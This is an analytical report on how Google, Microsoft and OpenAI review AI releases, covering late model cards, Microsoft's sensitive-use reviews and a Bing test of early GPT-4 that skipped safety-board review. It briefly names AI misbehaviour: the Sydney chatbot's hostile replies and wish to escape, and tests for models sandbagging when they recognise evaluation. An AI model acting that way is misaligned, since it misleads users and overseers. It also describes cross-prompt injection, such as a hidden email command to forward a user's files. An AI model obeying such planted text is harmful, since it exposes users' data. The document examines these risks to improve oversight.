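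The tuning also addressed a fault like Imagen's preference for lighter skin, which was one of Google's reasons for withholding that model in 2022. A safeguard against one kind of bias can therefore create another problem, so reviewers need to test the product again after the team makes the changes they requested.

In a memo to employees, Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised "improved launch processes", stronger evaluations and more red-teaming. He did not explain in the memo what the previous reviews had missed or who would have authority to delay the next launch. Albergotti (2024), who published the full memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, regarded the episode as a technical mistake that showed how fast Google was now moving.

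### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google gave everyone free access to an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but did not publish a model card. Google had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. It made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

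*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a timeline of the release. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental. On 16 April, Google published a six-page card along with a "preview" version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. The card did not mention external testing until 28 April, when Google added a reference to outside testers without naming them.

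A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release, including through development tests and "assurance evaluations", and that more documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). After the card appeared, Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was ready.

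Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, suggested two explanations for the delay. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the model reached all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google's statement contradicts the first explanation, and its argument about experimental releases fits the second. Google's failure to publish the model card on time therefore doesn't prove that it bypassed its review.

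In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne, according to TIME. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). This reply was reported five months after Google released the model. In April, the company had declined to answer reporters on the same point.

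The lawmakers also asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. This is the most useful demand in the letter, because Google released both Bard and Gemini 2.5 Pro under a label that it treated as a reason for different rules. People can act on a wrong or dangerous answer whatever Google calls the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of these documents, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and notes that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

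### The safety reports for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google documented its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, far more promptly. It released the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) with the launch in November 2025, along with the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which contained more information than earlier cards. Google also named Vaultis and Dreadnode among its outside assessors and confirmed that the UK AI Security Institute had received early access. Google had taken months to confirm the institute's role in testing Gemini 2.5.

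The safety report covers four areas of severe risk:

- information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- AI that speeds up AI research
- harmful manipulation of users

It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. These categories would have covered few of the problems employees reported with Bard. Bad advice about scuba diving would come under Google's ordinary content-safety reviews, which the severe-risk report is not designed to cover. Readers also can't tell from a company's justification of a release whether any reviewer disagreed.

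Gemini 3 was also an easier test of Google's process than Bard, because Google was no longer trying to catch up with ChatGPT from nothing. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that OpenAI's chief executive had declared a code red of his own within weeks of Gemini 3's launch.

The pressure had returned by 2026. On 30 September, Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon, its first top-tier model in a long time (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Despite the pressure, it first released the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers trusted access, external tests for weapons information, cybersecurity and manipulation, and whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Google released another version, Gemini 4 Carbon, to consumers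 and businesses on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

Releasing a model to security specialists first is a stronger precaution than calling a public chatbot an experiment, because it limits who can use the model. Google may have done this on its reviewers' advice, but a company can also start with a few partners for commercial or technical reasons. No public account from 2026 appears to describe a dispute inside Google like the one over Bard, and outsiders could not tell from a staged release whether one had occurred.

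## How Microsoft reviews AI products under its Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft checks its AI products against a rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard. The Standard is more specific than Google's AI Principles because it turns general aims such as fairness and transparency into tasks for product teams. It also makes some reviews compulsory. A team whose product could seriously affect people's lives must report it to a central office. Nearly all the public detail comes from Microsoft, mainly from three annual transparency reports, which are good evidence of the rules but weaker evidence of how staff apply them when a launch date is close.

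### Who reviews and who decides

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Members of the board of directors | Receives regular reports on progress and gives guidance |
| Responsible AI Council | Corporate vice-presidents from all parts of the business, led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott | Oversees the whole programme in quarterly meetings |
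| Office of Responsible AI | Central specialists | Writes the rules, advises teams and runs the reviews of high-risk uses |
| Division leads and "champions" | Employees inside the product groups | Help teams follow the Standard and prepare for reviews |
| AI Red Team | Professional testers, independent of product teams | Attacks the highest-risk products before release to find faults |

Each vice-president on the council is accountable for whether their division follows the Standard, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). They presumably have the authority to hold a product back, but they also run the divisions that want to sell it.

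The council can't make most launch decisions because it meets only four times a year, and Microsoft now handles about ten generative AI products or features every working day. In its 2025 and 2026 accounts of how it releases AI, Microsoft describes experts who give product teams "recommendations and requirements", but it does not name anyone who settles disputes between the experts and the teams. If a team can appeal to a vice-president who shares its launch target, it may be able to treat a requirement as advice. For some advanced models, Microsoft also shared a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI.

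In the three lines model, the Office of Responsible AI belongs in the second line, with the specialists who advise and challenge managers. The champions are closer to the first line because they work in the divisions whose products they help prepare. They can hear about a problem early, but they are less independent than the AI Red Team.

### The Standard since 2019

Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018 and wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019. It published the second version in June 2022, which consists of goals, each with numbered requirements. More than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers wrote the second version, according to a Microsoft reference guide.

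Under the "fit for purpose" goal, a system should be a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. In *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, Microsoft (2022) said it would apply this goal to any system that claims to infer people's emotions. Such a system could match its training labels perfectly and still be useless if facial expressions don't reliably reveal what people feel. Reviewers therefore have a rule for questioning the whole idea of a product, a rule that Rismani and colleagues had found missing from FMEA.

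The 2022 version of the standard predated ChatGPT, and in 2023 Microsoft added requirements for generative AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) groups these requirements under four headings from a US government framework, which are "govern" (setting rules and responsibilities), "map" (identifying risks), "measure" (testing for them) and "manage" (reducing them). In 2024 and 2025 Microsoft added guidance on newer features, such as chatbots that remember users and agents that operate a computer.

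Microsoft also published a Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025 for models that might help people build weapons or carry out major cyberattacks, or that might do expert-level work on their own. Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment of such a model if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. This is a much clearer commitment to stop than it makes for ordinary products.

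The latest version of the standard, described in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), is a complete rewrite by more than 80 employees from over 30 teams. It has separate categories for models, for platforms on which customers build their own AI, and for finished applications. Each category has core requirements that always apply and extra "scenario" requirements for particular risks. For example, a chatbot that remembers personal conversations comes under a new Sensitive Interactions Policy. Its developers must take steps to stop it from behaving as if it were human and to help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it.

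The rewritten Standard also has a separate chapter for AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies for its employees or customers. Before going ahead, a team has to document the remaining risk and its reasons for accepting it.

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the scenario requirements can change as capabilities and risks do. That should help the rules keep up with the technology, but it could also make them easier to relax. Outsiders would notice only if Microsoft published each change. When Google dropped its limits on weapons in 2025, people could tell because the old list was public.

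### Sensitive, restricted and unsupported uses

A Sensitive Use is one that needs extra review because of what it could do to people. Microsoft has three criteria, and a product needs to meet only one of them:

- It could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities. An example is a system that decides which patients get healthcare first.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. An example is a system that warns factory workers of danger, since a missed warning could leave someone hurt.
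- It could restrict or undermine human rights. An example is image recognition in public spaces, which could interfere with people's right to assemble.

The criteria cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse. A tool that ranks job applicants would meet the first criterion. Company X's smile detector would probably meet none of the criteria in a photo booth, but it could meet the third if the police connected it to street cameras.

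Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) defines two other labels that the company uses. The last example in the table is invented.

| Label | Meaning | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | The Office of Responsible AI has set specific limits on the use | The team must follow the limits, which can amount to a ban | Social scoring, meaning rating people by their behaviour, which EU law prohibits |
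| Sensitive | The use could have significant effects on people or society | The team must notify the Office and go through extra review | A tool that drafts conclusions for radiologists |
| Unsupported | Microsoft did not design or test the system for this foreseeable use, or advises customers against it | The team considers the use in its impact assessment | A vet using a radiology tool that Microsoft tested only on human patients |

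Microsoft can approve a sensitive use after a review, whereas the limits on a restricted use apply from the start. "Unsupported" is mainly a warning to customers, and Microsoft may have no way of knowing that a customer has ignored it.

The team fills out an impact assessment, a form describing whom the system might affect and how, to find out whether a product is sensitive. Microsoft's published 2022 Standard requires a team that finds a Sensitive Use to report it to the Office of Responsible AI and follow any requirements that result. The team must also check its systems again at least once a year. The annual check is important because a harmless product can become sensitive when it gains a new feature or a new kind of customer.

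The case then goes to a team with backgrounds in engineering, law, social science and other fields. For complex cases, the team can call on a Sensitive Uses Panel with further expertise in areas such as human rights and privacy. The review produces requirements that often go beyond the Standard's general rules.

Microsoft's process is stricter than the mostly voluntary system that Google employees described in 2023, but it still relies on the product team to recognise and report uses that need specialist review. Engineers who thought of an applicant-ranking tool as document search might answer the questions honestly and never send it to the specialists.

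### Copilot Cowork from the first questions to monitoring

Microsoft uses Copilot Cowork, an AI agent for office work that it released in 2026, as a case study of its current review process. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Cowork can send emails with attachments or schedule meetings.

A Microsoft employee who wants to release a generative AI product first answers a small set of factual questions. Software uses the answers to set a risk level and send the team the requirements that apply. Factual questions are sensible for non-experts because a question like "Can the product send an email by itself?" (an invented example) is harder to answer too optimistically than "Is the product risky?" A wrong answer could still lead to lighter requirements, and Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch these mistakes.

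The development of a generative application starts with an impact assessment, according to the 2024 report. Cowork also qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of its "agentic capabilities". None of the three criteria for Sensitive Use mentions autonomy, and the case study does not connect Cowork to any of them. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists another Sensitive Use review, of a feature that lets Microsoft 365 Copilot remember its users. The specialists also seem to review products because the technology is new, which is reasonable, but it means that a product in a Sensitive Use review does not always pose an obvious danger to someone's health or rights.

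The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified jailbreaks and cross-prompt injection among the main risks. In a jailbreak, a user tricks the model into ignoring its safety rules. In cross-prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. For example, an email could contain a hidden command to forward the user's files to a stranger. The reviewers were also concerned about harmful content and mistakes.

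Cowork's developers then ran the tests for these risks, and tests that developers run on their own product are quality control rather than an audit. Microsoft writes that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance", but it gives no figures in the case study and does not say what it compared them with. For products that Microsoft does not class as high-risk, the developers generally do the manual red-teaming as well, and others review their work before launch.

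The developers added several safeguards:

- Cowork can reach only data that the user already has permission to see.
- It refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics.
- It warns the user when it suspects a hidden instruction.
- It asks for approval before any action that sends or changes content, unless the user gave permission in the original instruction.

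The exception in the last safeguard is practical, since few people want to confirm that Cowork should send an email they have just asked for. But a user who writes "sort this out with the client" may not know whether Cowork will treat that as permission to send an email.

Before a product's release, specialists and the product team check that the team has identified, tested and reduced the risks. Microsoft first offered Cowork through an early-access programme in late March 2026 to see whether the safeguards worked for customers, then made it generally available in June.

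After release, Microsoft monitors its products and takes reports from outsiders. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In one case, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's main audit log, though a second logging system had recorded the activity. Microsoft searched over 90 million log entries, found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and fixed the fault. The incident supports monitoring products after release, because a pre-release review had either missed the gap or never looked for it.

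### Changes that Microsoft credits to its reviews

Microsoft credits the review most clearly in its account of Smart Impression, a tool that uses a radiologist's notes to draft the "impression", the last part of a radiology report. The impression summarises the findings that matter for treatment. The reviewers helped the developers identify a serious risk that the tool would mention something the radiologist had not found or leave out the location of a problem.

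To meet the reviewers' requirements, the developers then turned the feature off by default, so that a radiologist has to ask for each draft. They made it impossible to add a draft to a patient's record until a radiologist has reviewed and approved it. They also gave radiologists a way to report problems and wrote a guide to the tool's limits.

Microsoft approved Smart Impression with changes. It has not published the reviewers' written findings or the earlier design, so outsiders can't tell how much changed. A hospital might well have refused to buy a tool that added unchecked text to medical records, in which case the developers would have needed the step for approving the text even without Microsoft's review.

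Microsoft first tested the tool in a private trial with more than 100 radiologists, who produced 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists accepted half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits. These figures show that the tool was convenient, but they are poor evidence of accuracy, because a tired radiologist who trusts the software too much will also accept a draft unchanged. Microsoft names over-reliance as a common concern in its health reviews.

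Microsoft launched Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to its chatbot, in October 2024. Before the launch, the Sensitive Uses team had internal and external testers attack the product and helped design further tests. One danger was that the chatbot might imitate a real person's voice. The review led the developers to add a check that blocks any speech that differs too much from the voices on offer. Microsoft does not report how often the check fails.

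It is less clear how much credit the reviewers deserve for the safeguards in Copilot Health, which answers medical questions and can use a person's health records. Reviewers and developers together identified the risk that users would leave out something important. For example, someone with a sore calf might not mention a recent long flight, though the two together could point to a blood clot. The developers therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions and had more than 250 clinicians evaluate it. Microsoft released it in May 2026 only to selected adults in the United States, but attributes that limit to the group used in its research, not to a demand from the reviewers.

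Testing by the developers led to other changes. They noticed that MAI-Image-1, an image generator, could respond to a harmless request such as "people jumping on a trampoline" with unrequested pictures of children. They made the filter stricter to reduce the risk of inappropriate images of children, and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. The stricter filter is better evidence of a serious process than another disclaimer would be, because it made the product slightly worse for ordinary users.

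Microsoft tested a safeguard for Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that can process speech. Without it, the model guessed sensitive traits, such as a speaker's personality or country of origin, in response to 27% of prompts. The rate fell to 0.4% when the developers added an instruction not to guess them. But Microsoft released the model openly, so anyone who downloads it can leave the instruction out.

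Tests by outsiders can also lead to improvements. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tried to make the image tool Microsoft Designer illustrate false political stories. About 12% of the 275 resulting images had problematic content. After Microsoft improved the filters and tried NewsGuard's prompts again, it reported a rate of 3.6%. The improvement may be smaller for other prompts, because the developers knew which of NewsGuard's prompts had caused trouble.

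Microsoft's 2025 case studies on release decisions also include a new control over web searches in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Customers asked for the control after the product was on sale. The change was useful, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer can get a product changed before launch.

### What the review numbers leave out

Microsoft has published more figures on its reviews than Google has in recent years, but they cover different periods.

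| Period | Generative AI cases | Sensitive Use cases | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No figure here | No figure here | Nearly 70% of Sensitive Use cases concerned generative AI |
| 2024 | More than 1,300 | Share only | 77% of Sensitive Use cases concerned generative AI |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 | More than 450 | More than 30% of Sensitive Use cases concerned agents or similar autonomy |

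Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report* gives the figure for 2023. Almost a quarter of the over 1,900 submissions that the Sensitive Uses team has received since 2019 arrived in the latest 12-month period. Nearly 30% of the cases in that period involved products made for particular customers.

Microsoft is inconsistent about how many cases involved agents. In its detailed account of Sensitive Use reviews and its overview of trends, it reports that agents were involved in more than 30% of some 450 cases, or roughly 140. In a one-page summary, it applies 30% to the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases, which would be about 750. Both could be true, but an editing mistake in the summary seems more likely, so the smaller number is safer to use.

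The total of nearly 2,500 is also ambiguous, because Microsoft variously calls these cases submissions, reviews and releases. The three totals should normally differ, since a team can submit a product and later abandon it. If every submission did become a release, Microsoft refused none of them. Otherwise, the number of submissions that were never released would be more informative than the total.

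In its 2025 and 2026 accounts of release decisions, Microsoft does not say how many cases reviewers refused, delayed or changed. All the products in its main case studies reached users. Microsoft refused or restricted some products in earlier years, including face-analysis features and synthetic voices, but individual examples can't show how often this happens.

A larger number of reviews mostly reflects a larger number of products. Microsoft noted that many teams resubmitted applications in 2024 because they had switched to a newer model. If Microsoft reviewed five features of an application separately, it would have five cases instead of one, and users might be no safer. A ten-minute check of a small update also counts the same as a review that lasts months.

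A refusal rate would be useful but easy to misread. Suppose two companies each review 1,000 products and refuse three. At the first company, reviewers meet the developers at the proposal stage. They persuade 250 teams to change their designs, and another 40 teams drop an idea before submitting it. At the second, reviewers see finished products a week before launch and usually ask for a clearer warning label. Both have a refusal rate of 0.3%, and the first looks as lenient as the second because its figures leave out the 40 abandoned ideas.

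A high refusal rate wouldn't prove that a process was good either, since it could mean that developers learn the rules too late. To judge the reviewers' influence, outsiders would need to know how many products the reviewers changed substantially, how long they delayed launches, and how often executives rejected their requirements. Outsiders would also need to know whether the products caused fewer problems after release.

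An independent body has certified several Microsoft products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Health, under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate is evidence that Microsoft has a suitable system for managing risks and uses it, but not of how often that system stops a launch.

Microsoft could probably produce some of the missing figures without much extra work. In 2024 it introduced an internal tool that brings together the Standard's requirements and the review documents, and a dashboard that shows which requirements teams have completed. If the tool also records dates and reviewers' requests, Microsoft could count how many launches it delayed until a safeguard was in place.

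## Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India before safety board review

In 2022, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India search results from an early version of GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI had not yet announced. The two companies had a joint board to review such models before release, but it had not reviewed this test. Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model in India and later admitted it. This admission makes the evidence of a bypassed review stronger than accounts from former employees alone would be.

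### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI develops its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft builds them into its own products. Microsoft (2023) explained how the two companies reviewed these models in a submission dated 26 October 2023 for the British government's AI Safety Summit. They set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They also agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment", such as in a search engine.

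Microsoft did not give the thresholds in its description of the board, so outsiders can't check which models should have qualified. GPT-4 evidently qualified, because Microsoft named it among the models that had gone through the process.

For each review, staff documented how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. They drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of releasing models, and included adversarial tests and outside evaluations where they thought these appropriate. The review also covered the model's capabilities, which developers often don't fully know when they finish training it.

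After the joint board reviewed the model itself, Microsoft ran a second review without OpenAI. It examined the model as part of a particular product and checked whether the product's filters and other safeguards worked. This order makes sense because a team building a chatbot can design better safeguards if it already knows how the underlying model tends to fail.

Microsoft presented the board as a sign of foresight because the companies had created it well before any law required one. In that account, Microsoft did not mention the India test, which had taken place about a year earlier.

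### What users in India saw

A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor in February 2023 that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The chatbot's code name was Sydney.

By November 2022, users were complaining about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum. Willison (2023), in *Items tagged bing*, quotes a thread from 23 November, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot had argued with a user in India and kept returning to an imaginary battle between its creator and "Sophia". When the user objected, it replied that it did not want feedback and was "perfect and superior". Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes the same kinds of problems that users elsewhere had a few months later.

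These complaints do not prove that GPT-4 was misbehaving, because the person who complained may have been talking to an older model. Microsoft later said the test "mixed in" results from the early GPT-4 as part of a "small flight", an industry term for a trial with a limited group of users. It has not said how many people took part or which model wrote the replies on its forum.

The thread still matters because it was a public warning to Microsoft about its chatbot more than two months before the new Bing launched. Whichever model was responsible, a reviewer who read the thread would have known to test long, hostile conversations.

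### The launch of the new Bing

Microsoft opened its new AI-based Bing to a limited number of users in February 2023. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had a long conversation with the chatbot, in which it called itself Sydney and said that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved him. The newspaper put the exchange on its front page. Fortune (2023) reported a week later that users in India seemed to have encountered the same kind of behavior from the chatbot months earlier.

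OpenAI reportedly cautioned Microsoft against building its early model into Bing and mentioned the risk of "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. Business Today (2023) and Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* both relay this claim from a June 2023 report in The Wall Street Journal, so they are effectively a single source. Digital Trends concludes that Microsoft seems to have ignored the warning. Microsoft limited who could use the preview, but it released the chatbot with the fault that OpenAI had reportedly described.

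Microsoft published a document on its responsible-AI approach to the new Bing in April 2023, and summarised the launch again in its submission to the British government. It worked with OpenAI on red-teaming the model, then had specialists attack the chatbot over many rounds before the preview. Other testers used it as ordinary people would. Microsoft's main safeguards were:

- a gradual release, so that developers could fix problems before more people had access
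- links to the websites behind an answer
- filters that could block harmful text
- standing instructions to the model about how to behave
- a limit on the number of exchanges in one conversation

The last safeguard, a five-turn cap on conversations, shows the limits of the testing, because Microsoft introduced it only after users had published their strange conversations, according to Windows Central and Business Today. Either the pre-release tests missed the effect of long conversations, or they found it and Microsoft did not add a cap. The gradual release helped, since Microsoft could add the cap while the chatbot was still in preview. Business Today reported in June that allowing longer conversations without such outbursts had taken several months of work.

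Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi defended this way of working in February 2023, saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him and argues that companies should keep products in the lab until they are safe. The Decoder found contradictions between the launch and Microsoft's published rules for responsible AI, but also saw a case for developing large models with the public.

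Mehdi is right that ordinary users find faults professional testers miss, and users in India had reported some by November. But such testing only works if someone reads the complaints and acts on them before the next, larger release.

The public did not yet know which model it was testing. On 14 March, the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, Mehdi confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of the model for five weeks, according to GeekWire.

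The same month, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had dissolved its Ethics and Society team. The Office of Responsible AI, which runs the Sensitive Use reviews, remained. Microsoft therefore had fewer people working on ethics just as it was putting a new and poorly understood model into its products. The timing does not show that Microsoft closed the team over anything its members had said about Bing.

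### A denial and a correction

The India test became a public issue in June 2024, when nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher, told The New York Times that the Deployment Safety Board and the company's other protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down (Roose, 2024).

Kokotajlo gave the India test as his example. He said he had been told that Microsoft started it without the board's approval, and that the board heard about it through reports of Bing behaving strangely. By his account, the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. This was second-hand evidence from a critic of the company, and the article said only that "some OpenAI employees believed" the new Bing contained GPT-4.

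In his original reply, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The NZ Herald version of the article still carries that reply. Shaw added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the Bing story as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint, noted Microsoft's denial, and predicted that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed.

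Microsoft reversed itself after publication. Shaw said the company had found "after more research" that Bing did run a small test with an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but that they received approval later. He did not say when they were approved or what the board had looked at.

Nothing suggests that Shaw knew his first answer was false. But about a year and a half after the test, Microsoft could not immediately determine which model it had shown its users. A design history file of the kind SMACTR requires would have quickly shown which model it was.

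It can also take a lot of luck for a bypassed review to come to light. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would release former employees from such agreements. A spokeswoman also defended its safety record and said staff could raise concerns through an anonymous hotline.

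### The New Yorker investigation

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz revisited the test in a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* covered the investigation on 6 April 2026. Farrow and Marantz drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

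The most important new allegation was that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance. If so, the lapse was more than an oversight. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the allegation unless the advice came from more junior staff.

Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board of directors, reportedly heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. This board oversaw the whole company and was separate from the Deployment Safety Board. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

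Madhyamam places Microsoft's correction after the New Yorker investigation. In fact it was already in the updated New York Times article in 2024.

### Rosie Campbell's testimony

A month later, the test came up in court. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, had sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on AI safety and left after learning that the company would dissolve her team.

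Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", as reported in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She wanted safety processes that people knew the company followed reliably.

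Her testimony adds little to what Microsoft had already admitted, but she makes the best argument for why it matters. If staff may skip a review whenever they expect a model to be harmless, they have to judge its risks before anyone has reviewed them. They will probably be right most of the time, but the practice becomes dangerous the first time they underestimate a model's abilities.

Campbell testified for one side, and Musk owned a competitor, xAI. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Her answer weakens Musk's claim to be the more careful developer, but it is irrelevant to whether the board reviewed the India test in time.

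### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The trial also raised the possibility that OpenAI itself had bypassed safety board review for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that it announced in November 2023.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports that Altman told Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked in a recorded deposition whether she believed he was telling the truth, Murati answered "no". The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, because Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a very similar claim about it. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo contended that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one.

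McCauley said more generally in her deposition that OpenAI's directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and she described lies and resistance to oversight. Piedmont Exedra's report on her deposition does not connect these doubts to GPT-4 Turbo. In 2024, another former director, Helen Toner, said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell whether the processes worked. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues, and pointed to an independent review of the board's decision to dismiss Altman.

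Altman testified on 12 May 2026 and rejected Musk's accusation that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity", as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether he answered Murati's account of their conversation.

If Murati is right, Altman misdescribed the lawyers' position, but the rules may still not have required a review. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that an update to a model the board had already approved did not need a full review if it did not increase any dangerous capability. The strength of that argument depends on the thresholds and on who decides that an update is minor, and an executive who wants to release the model is a poor choice to make that decision.

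Molo also described his version of events to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Molo had asked him to assume the facts, so his answer is not evidence that they were true.

Tabios (2026) reported on 19 May, in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, that the jury had rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit. The suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI's or Microsoft's safety reviews were adequate, or whether GPT-4 Turbo should have gone to the board.

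### Bypassing a review and overruling one

The three releases differ in how much is known about what happened before them.

| Release | Review by the safety board | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | None beforehand, approval later | Microsoft's corrected statement |
| New Bing, February 2023 | A predecessor of the board approved it | Microsoft's statement |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Disputed | Murati's sworn evidence, which concerns what Altman told her |

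When an executive overrules a review, a written finding exists and someone with authority has accepted the risk. The dispute over Google's Bard, for example, was about who changed the finding and who read it. When a company bypasses a review, there is no finding, and nobody can be said to have accepted risks they were never told about.

Approving the test afterwards does not make up for the missed review, because the board could no longer protect the people who had already used the model. It could still decide whether Microsoft should continue, and it had real complaints to study. But its members also knew that nothing terrible had happened, which makes it harder to object, even though that is weak evidence that the test was safe.

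The proof is incomplete because neither company has published the rule that applied in 2022. Microsoft might argue that a small trial of an unfinished model was not yet a "deployment". Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" to the board also leaves some doubt about how formal the process was, although Microsoft dates it to 2021. However, the tests later received approval, which suggests that the companies thought they needed it.

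The February launch fits neither label well. Microsoft says the reviewers approved it. OpenAI's reported warning was serious, but it was advice from a partner rather than a negative finding by the body responsible for the review.

### A board shared by two companies

Unlike a review board inside one company, the Deployment Safety Board had no chief executive above it who could stop a product team. Microsoft ran Bing, and OpenAI's managers could not order Microsoft's engineers to switch off a test. The board also depended on each company to report what it was doing. If Kokotajlo's account is right, the board learned of the India test from complaints about Bing's behaviour.

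OpenAI also had reasons not to pursue the matter. It relied on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in it in 2023. No public evidence shows that this influenced the board, but reviewers might well hesitate to accuse a company their own organization depends on.

A developer's usage restrictions are also of little use if a partner can offer the same model under different terms. Gizmodo describes a report that the Pentagon tested OpenAI's models through Microsoft while OpenAI's policy still banned military use.

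One advantage of sharing a board is that people outside the product's company know about its reviews. Without OpenAI's staff, the public might never have learned about a small test in Bing.

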